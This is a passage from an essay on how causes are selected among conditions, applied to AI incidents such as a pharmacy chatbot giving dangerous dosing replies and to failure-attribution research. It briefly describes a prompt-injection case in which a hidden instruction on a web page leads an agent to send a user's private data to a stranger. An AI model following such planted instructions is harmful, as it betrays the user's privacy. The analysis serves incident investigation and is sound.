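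In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for an occasional dropped token, and it happened to hide a deeper fault in the approximate method of selecting tokens. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Compared with the months before, the removal made the difference and the faulty method was a background condition. Anthropic reversed the rewrite, but it also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. If the engineers had asked only what had changed, they could have restored the workaround and left the faulty method in place.

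Sometimes a comparison rules out the model's weights as the cause. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced another run of complaints to a changed default for how much the model reasons before answering, a caching change that discarded its earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt change meant to shorten its replies. These affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which developers call the models directly. If a model answers well through the API and badly through Claude Code, its weights are the same in both, so the cause must lie in the system around them.

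### Broadbent's reverse test

Broadbent proposes reversing the but-for test, so that a condition passes if it would have been absent had the harm not happened. If someone strikes a match in a dry, airy room and it lights, then had it not lit, they would not have struck it, but there would still have been oxygen in the room. So the strike can be the cause, while the oxygen is a mere condition, by which Broadbent means something that passes the but-for test and fails the reverse one.

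Broadbent checks such a claim by asking what we would infer if the effect had not occurred. Someone who found the match unlit would conclude that nobody had struck it, or not properly, and would not suspect a lack of air. The test also rules out the Queen's failure to water a plant that died because Jack forgot to water it. If the plant had lived, Jack would have watered it, but the Queen still wouldn't have. Broadbent proposes that every cause must pass this test, but passing it does not prove that a condition is a cause.

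The test gives an awkward result for a single reply in the pharmacy example, because only one of the four conditions, the draw, passes. If this customer had not received a dangerous reply, we would not infer that the chain had written a different prompt, because 94 of every 100 replies are harmless with the prompt in place. Suppose we know that the chatbot uses the new version with no filter, and we think it equally likely that the chain's instruction is there or not. Learning that one reply was harmless should lower the probability of the instruction only from 50% to about 49%. For the same reason, we would not infer that the chatbot used a different version or had a filter. We would infer a different draw.

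That verdict is strange if we want to know what went wrong with the chatbot, but it comes from asking about one reply. The test works better if the effect is the rate of 60 harmful replies per 1,000. Had the rate been lower, at least one of three features (the new version, the prompt and the lack of a filter) would have been absent, though we couldn't say which. Broadbent illustrates his rule for such cases with two people lifting a table. Had the table not risen, at least one of them would not have lifted, but we couldn't say which, so they jointly caused it to rise. By that rule, the three features of the pharmacy chatbot jointly caused the rate.

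To single out one of the three, we need to know which would most easily have been different. Just after the update, we would take a low rate as a sign that the new version had not yet reached this chain. Across all deployers, we would take it as a sign that the chain had an ordinary prompt, or had left its filter on, as most do. So the result of the reverse test depends on context, much as Mackie's field does. Broadbent accepts this, since he treats his test as a comparison with the nearest situation in which the effect is absent, and what counts as nearest depends on context.

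His account gives us a rule for choosing the comparison. We don't have to pick a causal field ourselves, because we can find one by asking what would have been different if the harm had not occurred. The rule works well for matches and arsonists, but less well for a system that behaves randomly, where the nearest harmless situation is usually one in which the same system happened to sample a different reply. An investigator can avoid this problem by asking about rates, but then the choice between explaining one reply and explaining a rate partly determines the comparison, as the field does in Mackie's account.

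### Does the field explain anything?

Broadbent's main objection to Mackie is that the causal field explains how our answer depends on our question, but not why we ask that question. He borrows an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. When a petrol station explodes, people name the spark as the cause. When a factory process that normally runs in a vacuum explodes, they name the air that leaked in. Both explosions needed a spark and oxygen. Mackie can say that people ask about different fields in the two places, but he has no account of why they do.

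The objection can be put as one of circularity. Placing oxygen in the field already means deciding that it is not the cause, so it can hardly explain that decision. Similarly, when the pharmacy chain chooses to compare this month with last month, it excuses its missing filter before looking at any evidence. Broadbent thinks this problem is especially serious in law. If a court compared a burnt warehouse with an empty plot of land, the builder would have made the difference just as the arsonist did. Yet we imprison only the arsonist, and we don't think we do so because we happened to pick a convenient comparison.

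A causal field can still leave more than one candidate cause. If the field is deployers of the new version, the prompt and the missing filter both remain as candidates. Mackie admitted that several conditions usually remain, and that we choose among them according to our interests. In his example, Brown swerves without warning into the path of Smith, who is driving straight ahead. Mackie says that Smith's driving caused the collision just as much as Brown's did, but that it is more important to mention Brown's for moral and legal purposes.

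I think Mackie's best reply would be that he never set out to explain why people ask the questions they do. He claimed that "A caused H" is short for "A caused H in relation to the field F", and once the speaker supplies F, the statement is true or false regardless of what the speaker wants. If the chain compares this month with last month, it cannot blame its old prompt for the rise, and if the developer compares its customers, it cannot cite the new version, because they all use it. Someone who suspects that the chain chose its comparison to hide the filter can name a different field and work out the answer from the same table.

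Causal statements can still be true on this reply, but it doesn't explain the petrol station case. People who hear of the explosion settle on the same field without discussing it, and a theory of selection should explain why. One proposal is that they treat whatever is normal for the place as background and look for what was abnormal there.

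## The view that the cause is the abnormal condition

### Hart and Honoré's two criteria

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed this proposal in *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985). A court may know that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and still have to decide whether some later event lets the defendant off. British judges often say that they decide this by common sense. Critics such as the legal scholar Jane Stapleton call that an empty slogan, as Summers (2018) recounts in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. Hart and Honoré thought judges might be relying on principles that ordinary people use too, and they tried to state them.

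Their first criterion is abnormality. People name as the cause whatever departed from the normal state or working of a thing. They say that a short circuit or lightning caused a house fire, not oxygen, because houses always contain oxygen. But if a fire breaks out in a laboratory or factory that keeps oxygen out during a delicate process, it makes sense to say that oxygen caused it. Much of what counts as normal comes from human habit and custom, so a failure to act can be a cause if people expected the act. Jack had promised to water his neighbour's plant and the Queen had not, so only his failure to water it was abnormal.

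The second criterion concerns choice. Suppose A throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken, B deliberately pours petrol on the flames just as they are dying, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the fire and A did not. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to A. The tracing stops at a "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" who exploits the situation that somebody else created. An act is not free in this sense if the person acts by mistake or under pressure from other people, a duty or a lack of alternatives. In the first edition, the person also had to intend the harm that followed. Hart and Honoré later called this a mistake and required only that the person treat the situation as an opportunity.

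In the pharmacy example the customer asked an honest question, so only the first criterion applies. The chain's prompt is rare, and its failure to include a filter breaks the developer's terms, so both are abnormal. The new model version looks more like a background condition, such as the oxygen in a fire, because all the developer's customers now use it.

### How this answers Mill

Mill saw that people name different conditions as the cause on different occasions and concluded that they choose capriciously. On Hart and Honoré's account, people apply the same rule in different circumstances by asking what was not as it normally is. The answer is a short circuit when a house catches fire, and oxygen when a fire starts in a factory that is normally kept free of it.

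The answer can also depend on who is asking. In Hart and Honoré's example of an Indian famine, a peasant who takes the government's food policy for granted blames the drought. An international food agency, which expects droughts in India, blames the government for not building up reserves.

Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, splits Mill's challenge into two tasks, finding the criteria people use and showing that it is reasonable to use them. Summers argues that psychologists' experiments have since supported both of Hart and Honoré's criteria, with some refinements, as descriptions of ordinary judgement. For the second task, Hart and Honoré point out that a factor present both when things go well and when they go badly cannot "make the difference" between the two. This fills the gap in Mackie's theory, because people who hear of the petrol station explosion would all compare it with an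 ordinary working day at the station.

### Lipton's doubts

Hart and Honoré claimed that courts use the ordinary notion of causation and that the two criteria describe this notion. In *Causation Outside the Law*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1992) found the case for the first claim strong but doubted the second. He thought the best way to test the first was to take a particular legal case and ask whether we would ordinarily have named the same cause as the court.

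Lipton's first objection to the criteria is that normal things have effects too. Sunshine warms rocks, and pneumonia kills old people. Hart and Honoré describe a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer, and Hart and Honoré say each names what is abnormal from their own point of view. Lipton replies that the parsnips would explain the indigestion even if the man ate them at every meal. Similarly, if every deployer told its chatbot never to refer anyone to a pharmacist, that instruction would still help explain the dangerous replies.

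The criteria also count some conditions as causes when they aren't. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and later collides with a lorry at a crossing. If he hadn't sped, he would have reached the crossing at a different time and missed the lorry. The speeding was abnormal and a but-for condition, yet few people would call it the cause, because it did not make a collision at that crossing more likely. Server load could play the same part in a chatbot failure. Without an unusual rush of other users, one customer might have received a harmless answer, but the rush doesn't make dangerous answers more common.

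Lipton proposed two conditions for a cause. It must significantly raise the likelihood of the effect, and it must be a difference between this case and a contrasting case without the effect. The pharmacy table shows that the new version, the prompt and the missing filter all meet the first condition, and an investigator can establish this without asking what is normal. Choosing among the three then depends on the contrast. Lipton admitted that he had not explained why people select one contrast over another, which normality was meant to explain.

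### Ranking causes by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, built normality into a mathematical model of causation. Their basic model is a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. For a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen, the variables $M$, $O$ and $F$ are 1 if the match, the oxygen and the fire are present and 0 if they are not, and

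$$F = \min(M, O).$$

To this they add an ordering of possible situations, where $s \succeq s'$ means that situation $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$, and $s \succ s'$ means that it is strictly more normal. The ordering may leave some pairs of situations unranked. To test a candidate cause, we change it and see whether the harm disappears. If it does, the new situation is a "witness" for that cause. (The full definition also lets us change other conditions, to handle cases like Billy's backup throw, but the pharmacy example doesn't need this.)

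Under this ordering, a candidate counts as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as what actually happened. Among the candidates that meet this condition, people are most inclined to name the one with the most normal witness.

For an ordinary fire, let $s_1$ be an unlit match in ordinary air, $s_2$ the fire as it happened, and $s_3$ a match struck where there is no oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock order them as

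$$s_1 \succeq s_2 \succ s_3.$$

Oxygen fails the test because its witness, $s_3$, is less normal than the fire itself. The match passes, with $s_1$ as its witness. In a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, $s_3$ is no longer abnormal, so oxygen can be a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock leave chance out of their equations, so we have to hold the random draw fixed to apply their model to the pharmacy. For at least 32 of the 60 harmed customers, an ordinary prompt, a working filter or the previous model version would each have prevented the harm. The filter would have missed 20 of the 60, and each of the other two changes would have failed for at most 4.

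| Condition removed | Resulting situation | What remains unusual or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's prompt | "Standard prompt": new version, ordinary prompt, no filter | The missing filter, which 10% of deployers share and the terms forbid |
| Missing filter | "Filter on": new version, chain's prompt, working filter | The prompt, which 2% of deployers share and the terms permit |
| New version | Previous version, chain's prompt, no filter | The prompt, the missing filter and a version that no other customer uses |

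A standard prompt with the filter off and the unusual prompt with the filter on are each more normal than what happened, since each has one fewer oddity. So the prompt and the missing filter both count as causes. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline, two situations are incomparable if each is more typical than the other in some respect, unless there is a reason to weigh one respect against the other. Here the first situation has the more typical prompt and the second has the more typical filter setting, so neither ranks above the other.

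A modeller can add such a reason, but the result depends on which norm supplies it. If deployers choose their prompts and filter settings independently, 9.8% of them are in the "standard prompt" situation and 1.8% are in "filter on". "Standard prompt" is therefore the more normal situation by frequency, which makes the prompt the leading cause. If the norm is the developer's terms, the missing filter is the leading cause, because "standard prompt" breaks a rule and "filter on" doesn't.

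If what all customers use is normal, then returning this chain to the previous version makes the situation less normal, and the new version doesn't count as a cause at all. It does count as a cause under the developer's published standard, because a model that answers dosing questions itself is not working as it should. The new version has the same effect on the rate of harm under either standard.

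### When a user's misuse stops the tracing

Suppose a poisoner, instead of an honest customer, asks the pharmacy chatbot for a dangerous dose and gives it to a relative, who dies. The poisoner's act is free, deliberate and informed, and it exploits a weakness the pharmacy chain created. By Hart and Honoré's second criterion, the poisoner caused the death, and we don't trace it back to the pharmacy chain or the developer.

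Hart and Honoré allow an exception when the earlier act created an opportunity that people are known to exploit often. In Lipton's example, someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief takes it. The owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss. Hart and Honoré contrast this with a case in which a defendant negligently left a lift shaft unguarded. A boy who knew the lift wasn't there pretended to be its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. The defendant was not liable, because hardly anyone would expect such a trick.

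The chain's position therefore depends partly on how often people try to get dangerous information from chatbots, whether the chain knew, and whose job it was to stop them. A duty to guard against an act would have no effect if the act always excused the person who had the duty. The House of Lords applied this reasoning in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2000), where a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk had hanged himself in his cell. The police had a duty to prevent this, so his deliberate act did not end their liability, although the Lords halved the damages.

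An output filter exists to block dangerous replies, whatever the reason for the request, so the chain could hardly argue that the poisoner's misuse displaced its own decision to switch the filter off as the cause. The developer has a better argument, since it required deployers to keep the filter on. But if it knew that one deployer in ten ignored the requirement, it was relying on a safeguard it knew was often missing.

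Lipton thinks negligence can remain a cause even when people rarely exploit it, as long as it significantly raised the likelihood of the harm. Leaving the lift shaft open was a cause of the injury if the boy was only seizing a chance for mischief, but not if he was bent on harm and would almost certainly have found another way. Likewise, the missing filter contributed little if the poisoner would have looked the dose up elsewhere, and a lot if a refusal would have ended the attempt. This seems the better test for chatbots, because an investigator can look for evidence on it without deciding how common misuse must be to count as "commonly exploited".

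Halpern and Hitchcock's version makes the effect of misuse a matter of degree. In their example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They treat Bob's carelessness as the least abnormal of the possible faults, Anne's negligence as more abnormal, and malice by Bob as the most abnormal. If Bob was careless, the witness without Anne's negligence is more normal, so her negligence is the leading cause. If he was malicious, the witness without his malice is more normal, so his malice is the leading cause and Anne's negligence is a lower-ranked one. In the poisoner case, this ranks the misuse first and still counts the chain's missing filter as a cause, whereas Hart and Honoré would have to choose between them.

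### Whether a model's own act can stop the tracing

If a model's reply were a free, deliberate and informed act, the search for a cause could stop at the model, and neither the developer nor the chain would have caused the harm. Hart and Honoré's wording rules this out because it mentions only human beings. But they were not thinking of AI systems, so the reasons for their rule matter more than its wording.

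Setting aside whether a model can act freely, the pharmacy chatbot was following an instruction to "always answer", much like an employee under orders. Hart and Honoré do not count acts done under pressure or obligation as free.

Summers describes another reason for treating deliberate acts as special, which is that people see them as more robust causes. A cause is robust if the result would still have followed had other conditions been different. Someone determined to burn down a forest will find another match if the first one fails. The pharmacy chatbot is different, because changing its prompt prevents most of the harm. An AI agent that tried one route after another until it reached its goal would be more like the arsonist, and researchers could test for this by blocking some of the routes.

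Even then, investigators would have a reason not to stop at the model. If they trace a fire to an arsonist, a person can answer for it. A model cannot pay damages or go to prison, and stopping there would leave out the company that trained it. The first criterion avoids this problem. A model that departs from its developer's published standard can be an abnormal condition, as failed brakes are, and investigators can go on to ask who was responsible for making sure it worked properly.

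### The objection that causation should not depend on values

If norms help to determine causes, the developer could change what caused the harm by rewriting its terms. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves raise the general worry that causation would become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objectivity lies in the equations. These describe what would happen if somebody changed each condition, and anyone who can run the experiment can check them. Saying afterwards that one condition actually caused the harm is a more specialised judgement, which people use mainly to assign responsibility. Halpern and Hitchcock think this judgement is the wrong place to look for objectivity. Lewis would bring values in one step later, when we choose which of the causes to mention.

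Both sides would accept the pharmacy table but disagree about whether "the new version was not a cause" could be true. Lewis's usage is safer for a published finding, because many readers would take that sentence to mean that the new version made no difference.

To use norms to pick out the cause, we must also be able to identify them before we know the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" is useless here, because we can't tell whether someone broke it until we have decided who caused the problem. The developer's standard on dosing questions meets this requirement, but a promise that its models will "do no harm" would not.

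Norms can also weaken when people often break them. If a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers is notoriously unreliable, nobody expects him to do it, and the philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be just as much to blame, but that people would be less inclined to call him the cause and would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose him. Similarly, if most deployers switched off their filters, people could become less inclined to call a switched-off filter the cause of a failure.

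### The objection that the modeller can choose the verdict

Halpern and Hitchcock admit in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking what happened as more normal than every witness for that claim. They calculate in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2012) that five yes-or-no variables produce 32 possible situations, which gives the modeller about 2.6 × 10³⁵ strict orderings to choose from. The pharmacy example has five such variables if we count the draw and the harm.

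In practice, a modeller has less freedom than that number suggests. Once we say which setting of each condition is typical, and assume that effects normally follow from their causes, most of the ordering is settled and we need to list only the exceptions. People can also challenge the choice of typical settings. The 2011 paper names public sources for it, including statistics, laws, contracts and standards of proper functioning. If a seat belt weaker than the legal standard breaks in a fatal crash, it can count as a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances of the crash. Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect such sources always to single out one correct ordering, but they do expect them to allow a "rational critique of models".

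In the pharmacy example, a working filter is clearly more normal than a missing one, since 90% of deployers keep the filter on and the terms require it. How "standard prompt" ranks against "filter on" remains open, and an investigator who ranks them should say which norm they used.

Jonathan Schaffer thinks Hart and Honoré's account handles the standard cases only because it is so vague that it hardly differs from Mill's view. With Thomas Blanchard, he asks whether driving at the speed limit is normal, because it is legal, or abnormal, because most people speed. Fischer answers that context usually decides. A court looking for the cause of an accident will care about the speed limit, however many people ignore it. This answer works less well for AI systems, where the terms of service, a published standard and common practice may all bear on one reply, and a court or an investigator has few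 precedents for choosing among them.

### Products too new to have a normal state

People have long known what houses, matches and petrol stations are normally like, but a model version may be only a few weeks old when it fails, with few statistics and no settled customs around it. If we take the previous version as normal, the new one is a deviation, but if we take whatever customers are using now as normal, the new version is part of the background, even if every customer received it automatically.

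Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering allows a modeller to leave the two situations unranked. But a candidate counts as a cause only if its witness is at least as normal as what happened, and an unranked witness does not meet that condition. The new version would then not count as a cause, simply because nobody could say what was normal. If the modeller instead treats the two versions as equally normal, the new version does count. A developer could benefit from leaving the situations unranked without having shown anything about its model.

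Some norms apply without a history of past behaviour. The developer's terms and published standard applied from the day of release, so the new version can be abnormal on its first day if it fails to meet that standard. But behaviour that no standard mentions is likely to be common in new systems, and these norms can't be used to judge whether it is abnormal.

Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people single out causes to find something to correct, and that abnormal conditions are usually the right ones to correct. If they are right about the purpose, an investigator of a weeks-old product can ask what somebody could change without first deciding what is normal for it.

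## The view that the cause is what can be changed

### Collingwood and causes as recipes

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood connected causes with what people can do. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) explains that he thought the word "cause" had three senses. In one, a person causes another to act by giving them a motive. In another, one natural event causes another with nobody involved, though Collingwood thought scientists would do better to speak of laws in such cases. In the sense used in practical work, the cause of an event is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event.

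In this practical sense, the cause for any given person is the condition that this person can produce or prevent, and "for a mere spectator there are no causes." The pharmacy chain's engineers can rewrite the prompt and switch the filter back on, so those two conditions can be causes for them. They can't alter the weights, so the weights can't be a cause for them, although the developer might well name the weights as the cause.

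Douglas Gasking (1955) compared causes to recipes. According to *Causalita e manipolazione* (2013), he held that we learn from childhood how to change things, and that when we can produce B by producing A, we call A the cause of B. Georg Henrik von Wright took up the approach in the 1970s. Peter Menzies and Huw Price later called it the agency theory of causation. In Price's version, A is a cause of B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

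Some philosophers think the later theories misread the earlier ones. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* denies that Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright were trying to reduce causation to manipulation, and Popa reads Collingwood's three senses of "cause" as three kinds of explanation. On that reading, an engineer who says the prompt was the cause is telling us where she can act, and she isn't denying that the weights contributed.

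### Interventions that nobody has to carry out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says that manipulability theories all share the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Woodward's 2003 book drops the requirement that a person be able to make the change. It defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.

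For the pharmacy chatbot, let $H$ be a harmful reply. Let $W$, $P$ and $D$ be 1 if the new version, the chain's prompt and the missing filter are present, and 0 if they are not. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\ldots)$ means that somebody sets the variables to these values. Then

$$\Pr(H \mid \mathrm{do}(W=1, P=1, D=1)) = 0.06, \qquad \Pr(H \mid \mathrm{do}(W=1, P=1, D=0)) = 0.02.$$

The probability changes, so the missing filter is a direct cause. The filter makes no difference with the old version and an ordinary prompt, but the definition requires only that it make a difference for at least one setting of the other variables.

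An intervention must set the condition directly, overriding whatever normally controls it, and must affect the outcome only through that condition. If the chain rewrites its prompt and restores its filter in the same release, and harmful replies fall from 60 to 2 per 1,000, the chain can't tell how much of the fall came from the prompt.

Under Woodward's definition, the weights, the prompt, the filter and the random draw all count as causally relevant, whether or not anyone has the access or resources to change them. The view that *the* cause is the best place to intervene adds a claim about which of these to select, and someone can accept the definition but reject that claim.

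### The best place to intervene

Hitchcock and Knobe defend a version of the claim about selection in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They ask why people name causes, since anyone who knows how the outcome depends on each condition can already predict the effect of any change. They answer that there are far too many possible changes, and naming a cause picks out the factors that somebody *should* change from all those that somebody could. For example, a student who got an F would not have got it if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both statements may be true, but only the first is useful to her.

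One of their examples is a department whose administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk, while professors must buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on average) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8). Either of them could have prevented the problem. But stopping the assistant would let the professor go on breaking the rule and would inconvenience someone who had kept it.

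Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people were simply blaming the professor by including a case with a good outcome in a study of 3,422 people. A doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist gives the other required signature, and the patient recovers. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, yet people were more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused it than that the pharmacist's did (3.9 against 2.5). The doctor's decision is also the one to encourage if the hospital wants more patients to get the drug, because pharmacists sign such requests anyway.

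Hitchcock and Knobe claim that the ordinary criteria for naming causes, which favour abnormal factors, generally direct people towards good repairs, though not always the best one. They don't think that people consciously search for the best repair.

The psychologist Adam Morris and his colleagues propose that causal judgements indicate how well future interventions would work. They treat whether something was a cause and how much of a cause it was as a single question. After a forest fire, people would rate the colour of the camper's shirt zero, the oxygen low and the match high. Woodward thinks this merges two kinds of judgement. He cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions, in which one object produces an effect just before another would have. People gave the first object the top rating and the second zero, however often each kind of event usually happened. If they had been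 looking for the best intervention, those frequencies should have mattered.

It is also unclear whether people who name a cause are thinking about how to produce the effect or how to prevent it. Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, and the leaves are usually there. Someone who wants to start a fire should bring a match, which would explain why people call the match the cause. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either. But when either of two diseases alone would have killed a patient, people tend to name the more common one, which makes sense only if they are thinking about prevention.

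Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard found a case that the goal of prevention doesn't explain well. They showed people animations in which a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both reached it. When both were blocked, people looking for an obstacle to remove should have named the ball that was usually blocked, but their answers split evenly between the two. Woodward notes that this makes sense if people were thinking about how to produce the same result again, since blocking either ball would do it. So no single goal explains all the judgements. Accident investigators do know that their goal is prevention, but then the account gives them no reason to prefer one necessary condition to another.

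Woodward adds that anyone who takes "optimal intervention" literally should also consider how hard each factor is to change. Lightning strikes and lit matches are both rare, but lightning is hard to control and matches are easy to produce. He suggests testing whether the difficulty of changing a factor affects which cause people choose.

### Control as a reason for selection

Medical researchers often agree on the cause of a disease. In *Causal Control*, the philosopher Lauren Ross argues that they agree because they share the goal of controlling the disease.

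On her account, they first settle what they want to explain, usually why some living people have the disease and others don't. They then ask whether a factor gives any control over that difference. Vitamin C does for scurvy, but oxygen doesn't, because taking it away would kill patients rather than cure them. Finally, they compare the remaining factors and select those whose control is specific, probable and stable. Lack of sleep, for example, makes people more likely to catch flu, but nobody calls it the cause of flu.

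Ross calls this selection pragmatic because it serves a practical goal, and objective because the facts determine which factors serve that goal. In *Causal selection in biochemistry* (2017), she makes the same argument about the factors biochemists select to explain metabolism.

In the pharmacy case, we need to explain why the chatbot gave a harmful answer rather than a harmless one. Shutting it down would prevent the harm, but it would also stop the harmless answers. Returning to the previous version, using an ordinary prompt or restoring the filter would each give some control over whether answers are harmful. Restoring the filter gives the least control, since it leaves 20 harmful replies per 1,000, while either of the other changes leaves 4.

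The prompt and the new version tie on those two numbers, and they would tie under any rule that uses only the rates, because swapping them throughout the pharmacy table leaves every rate the same. The chain therefore has to compare the cost, speed and side effects of each repair.

### Breaking the tie

The chain can rewrite its prompt in minutes. It would need the developer's help to go back to the previous version of the model, and it would lose whatever else the update improved. An ordinary prompt also has a drawback, because the chatbot will send more customers to a pharmacist. Changing the prompt still seems the better repair for this chain.

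The prompt also allows finer adjustments. C. Kenneth Waters (2007) proposed a standard for selecting causes that *Causal selection in context* (2025) calls fine-grained causal specificity. A cause fully meets it if it can take several states and each state produces a distinct effect, or nearly so. A prompt comes closer to this than an on-off filter does. The chain can change how the chatbot handles dosing questions without changing its instructions about opening hours, which should limit side effects.

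Hitchcock and Knobe describe a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that whoever could have avoided a harm most cheaply caused it. Holding that party legally responsible gives an incentive to the people who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The chain could have avoided most of this harm by leaving one sentence out of its prompt. Hitchcock and Knobe's own criteria concern what is normal and don't include economic cost.

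The tie also disappears if the goal is to protect every deployer's customers, assuming that deployers choose their prompts and filter settings independently and that each receives the same number of requests like this one.

| Repair, made wherever it applies | Harmful replies per 1,000 at this chain | Average per 1,000 across all deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 2.6 |
| Previous version | 4 | 0.04 |
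| Ordinary prompt | 4 | 2.2 |
| Filter on | 20 | 2.4 |

Going back to the previous version would prevent about 98% of the harm across all deployers, and replacing the unusual prompts would prevent about a sixth of it. Few deployers use such a prompt, but the new version produces 2 harmful replies per 1,000 even for careful deployers.

A developer looking for the best repair should therefore consider its own new version first. Someone looking for a statistically unusual condition would overlook that version because every deployer uses it, so this is one of the cases in which Hitchcock and Knobe's criteria miss the best intervention.

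### How investigators sort the causes of AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues classify the causes of AI agents' failures with repairs in mind. System factors include training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information that an agent encounters in use. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are the most immediate causes of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. An investigator who finds that an agent misread a request therefore still has to find the factor behind the mistake before there is anything to repair.

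Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Poor screening of incoming text is a system factor, and the page is a contextual factor. The developer could improve the screening, and someone could also block sites known to carry such instructions.

Some factors fit two categories. A reward signal, which scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. If the signal rewards the wrong thing, developers can redesign it or explain the goal better. The advice to categorise doubtful factors by the most useful repair is sensible for one investigation, but later counts of incidents by category will partly reflect which repairs the investigators had in mind.

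Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They think a database can use several classifications, because a list of causes and a list of harms serve different purposes. They also want companies to record safeguards, approvals and changes made after release. Without such records, an investigator might learn that the pharmacy's filter was off but not that somebody had decided to switch it off, or who could reverse the decision.

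### Automated failure attribution

An agent working on a long task may take dozens of steps, such as calculations, searches and calls to other software. Researchers have begun to automate the search for the step at which a failed run went wrong. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction could rescue the run. To test step $j$, they keep everything before it, replace it with a corrected step, and let the model redo everything after it. The root cause is step $k$, where

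$$k = \min\{\, j : \text{some replacement for step } j \text{ leads to a correct result} \,\}.$$

Suppose a mistake in step 4 of a calculation leads to a wrong figure in step 9, and correcting either would produce the right answer. Zhu and colleagues would name step 4 as the cause and treat step 9 as its consequence. They rightly call this rule a "convention". Someone who wanted to know how late a supervisor could still save the run might instead choose the last step whose correction would fix the answer, and would agree with them about every causal fact.

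Read literally, the convention would usually make the first step the root cause in the problems Zhu and colleagues use. The model solves each of these problems on some attempts and fails on others, so a good enough first step could usually have led to success. In practice, they compare a failed run with a successful one, test the places where the two diverge, and work backwards from the end until a repair succeeds. This saves them from testing every step, but it can stop at a later step than their definition picks out.

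They use the results to train a smaller model to diagnose failed runs. Part of its reward depends on whether the original model succeeds after receiving the diagnosis, so a diagnosis that happens to help can be rewarded even if it identifies the wrong step. This is reasonable if the aim is to get more problems right. The method also considers only steps within a run, so it could never identify the pharmacy's weights, system prompt or missing filter as the cause.

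Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, look for root causes outside the run, in the system prompts, knowledge bases, tool descriptions and task-specific instruction files that guide an agent. All of these can be repaired without retraining the model. The researchers, who work at Amazon, tested their system on 60 synthetic conversations of up to 16 steps with known faults. It found the faulty step 72.7% of the time and repaired 82% of the failures.

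The repairs probably succeeded more often than the diagnoses because a second AI agent inspects the materials and can overrule the first diagnosis. This agent must decide whether information is missing or out of date. It was right 33% of the time without reading the files and 83% of the time after reading them.

Zhao and colleagues planted every fault in materials their system could repair. Their success rates therefore don't apply to failures that come from the weights, where the system would have to attribute the failure to something else or find no cause. A company that can't retrain its model can reasonably restrict its search this way, provided it reports the result as the best repair among the things it searched.

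### Causes that nobody can fix

Astrophysicists make causal claims about processes inside distant stars, which nobody can manipulate. If causes are the things people can manipulate, those claims make no sense. Menzies and Price reply that we recognise such causes by their resemblance to things we can manipulate. Popa gives the example of the solar system's movements, which nobody can alter but which resemble a computer simulation that people can alter. For Woodward, a causal claim requires only a true statement about what would happen if the condition were different. Ross applies this idea to genetic diseases. When doctors say that a mutation causes Huntington's disease, they mean that changing the gene would change whether the patient had the disease, even if nobody can change it.

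These replies work for causal relevance, but choosing one factor as the cause remains difficult. A rule that counts only what people can actually change leaves out real causes that nobody can act on, while a rule that counts hypothetical changes excludes almost nothing. It would not even exclude the pharmacy customer's question, since the customer could have chosen not to ask.

Ross avoids this by first asking whether a factor gives any control, and only then how good that control is. An investigator can likewise list the weights as a cause and recommend changing the prompt. Doctors do something similar with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly process phenylalanine, a component of protein. They treat it through diet but cite both the diet and the gene mutation as causes.

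Being able to change a condition isn't enough to make it the cause either. The chain could remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, but almost every customer who sent the same request would then get the same reply, and the most probable wording might be the dangerous one.

### Repairs that hide a fault

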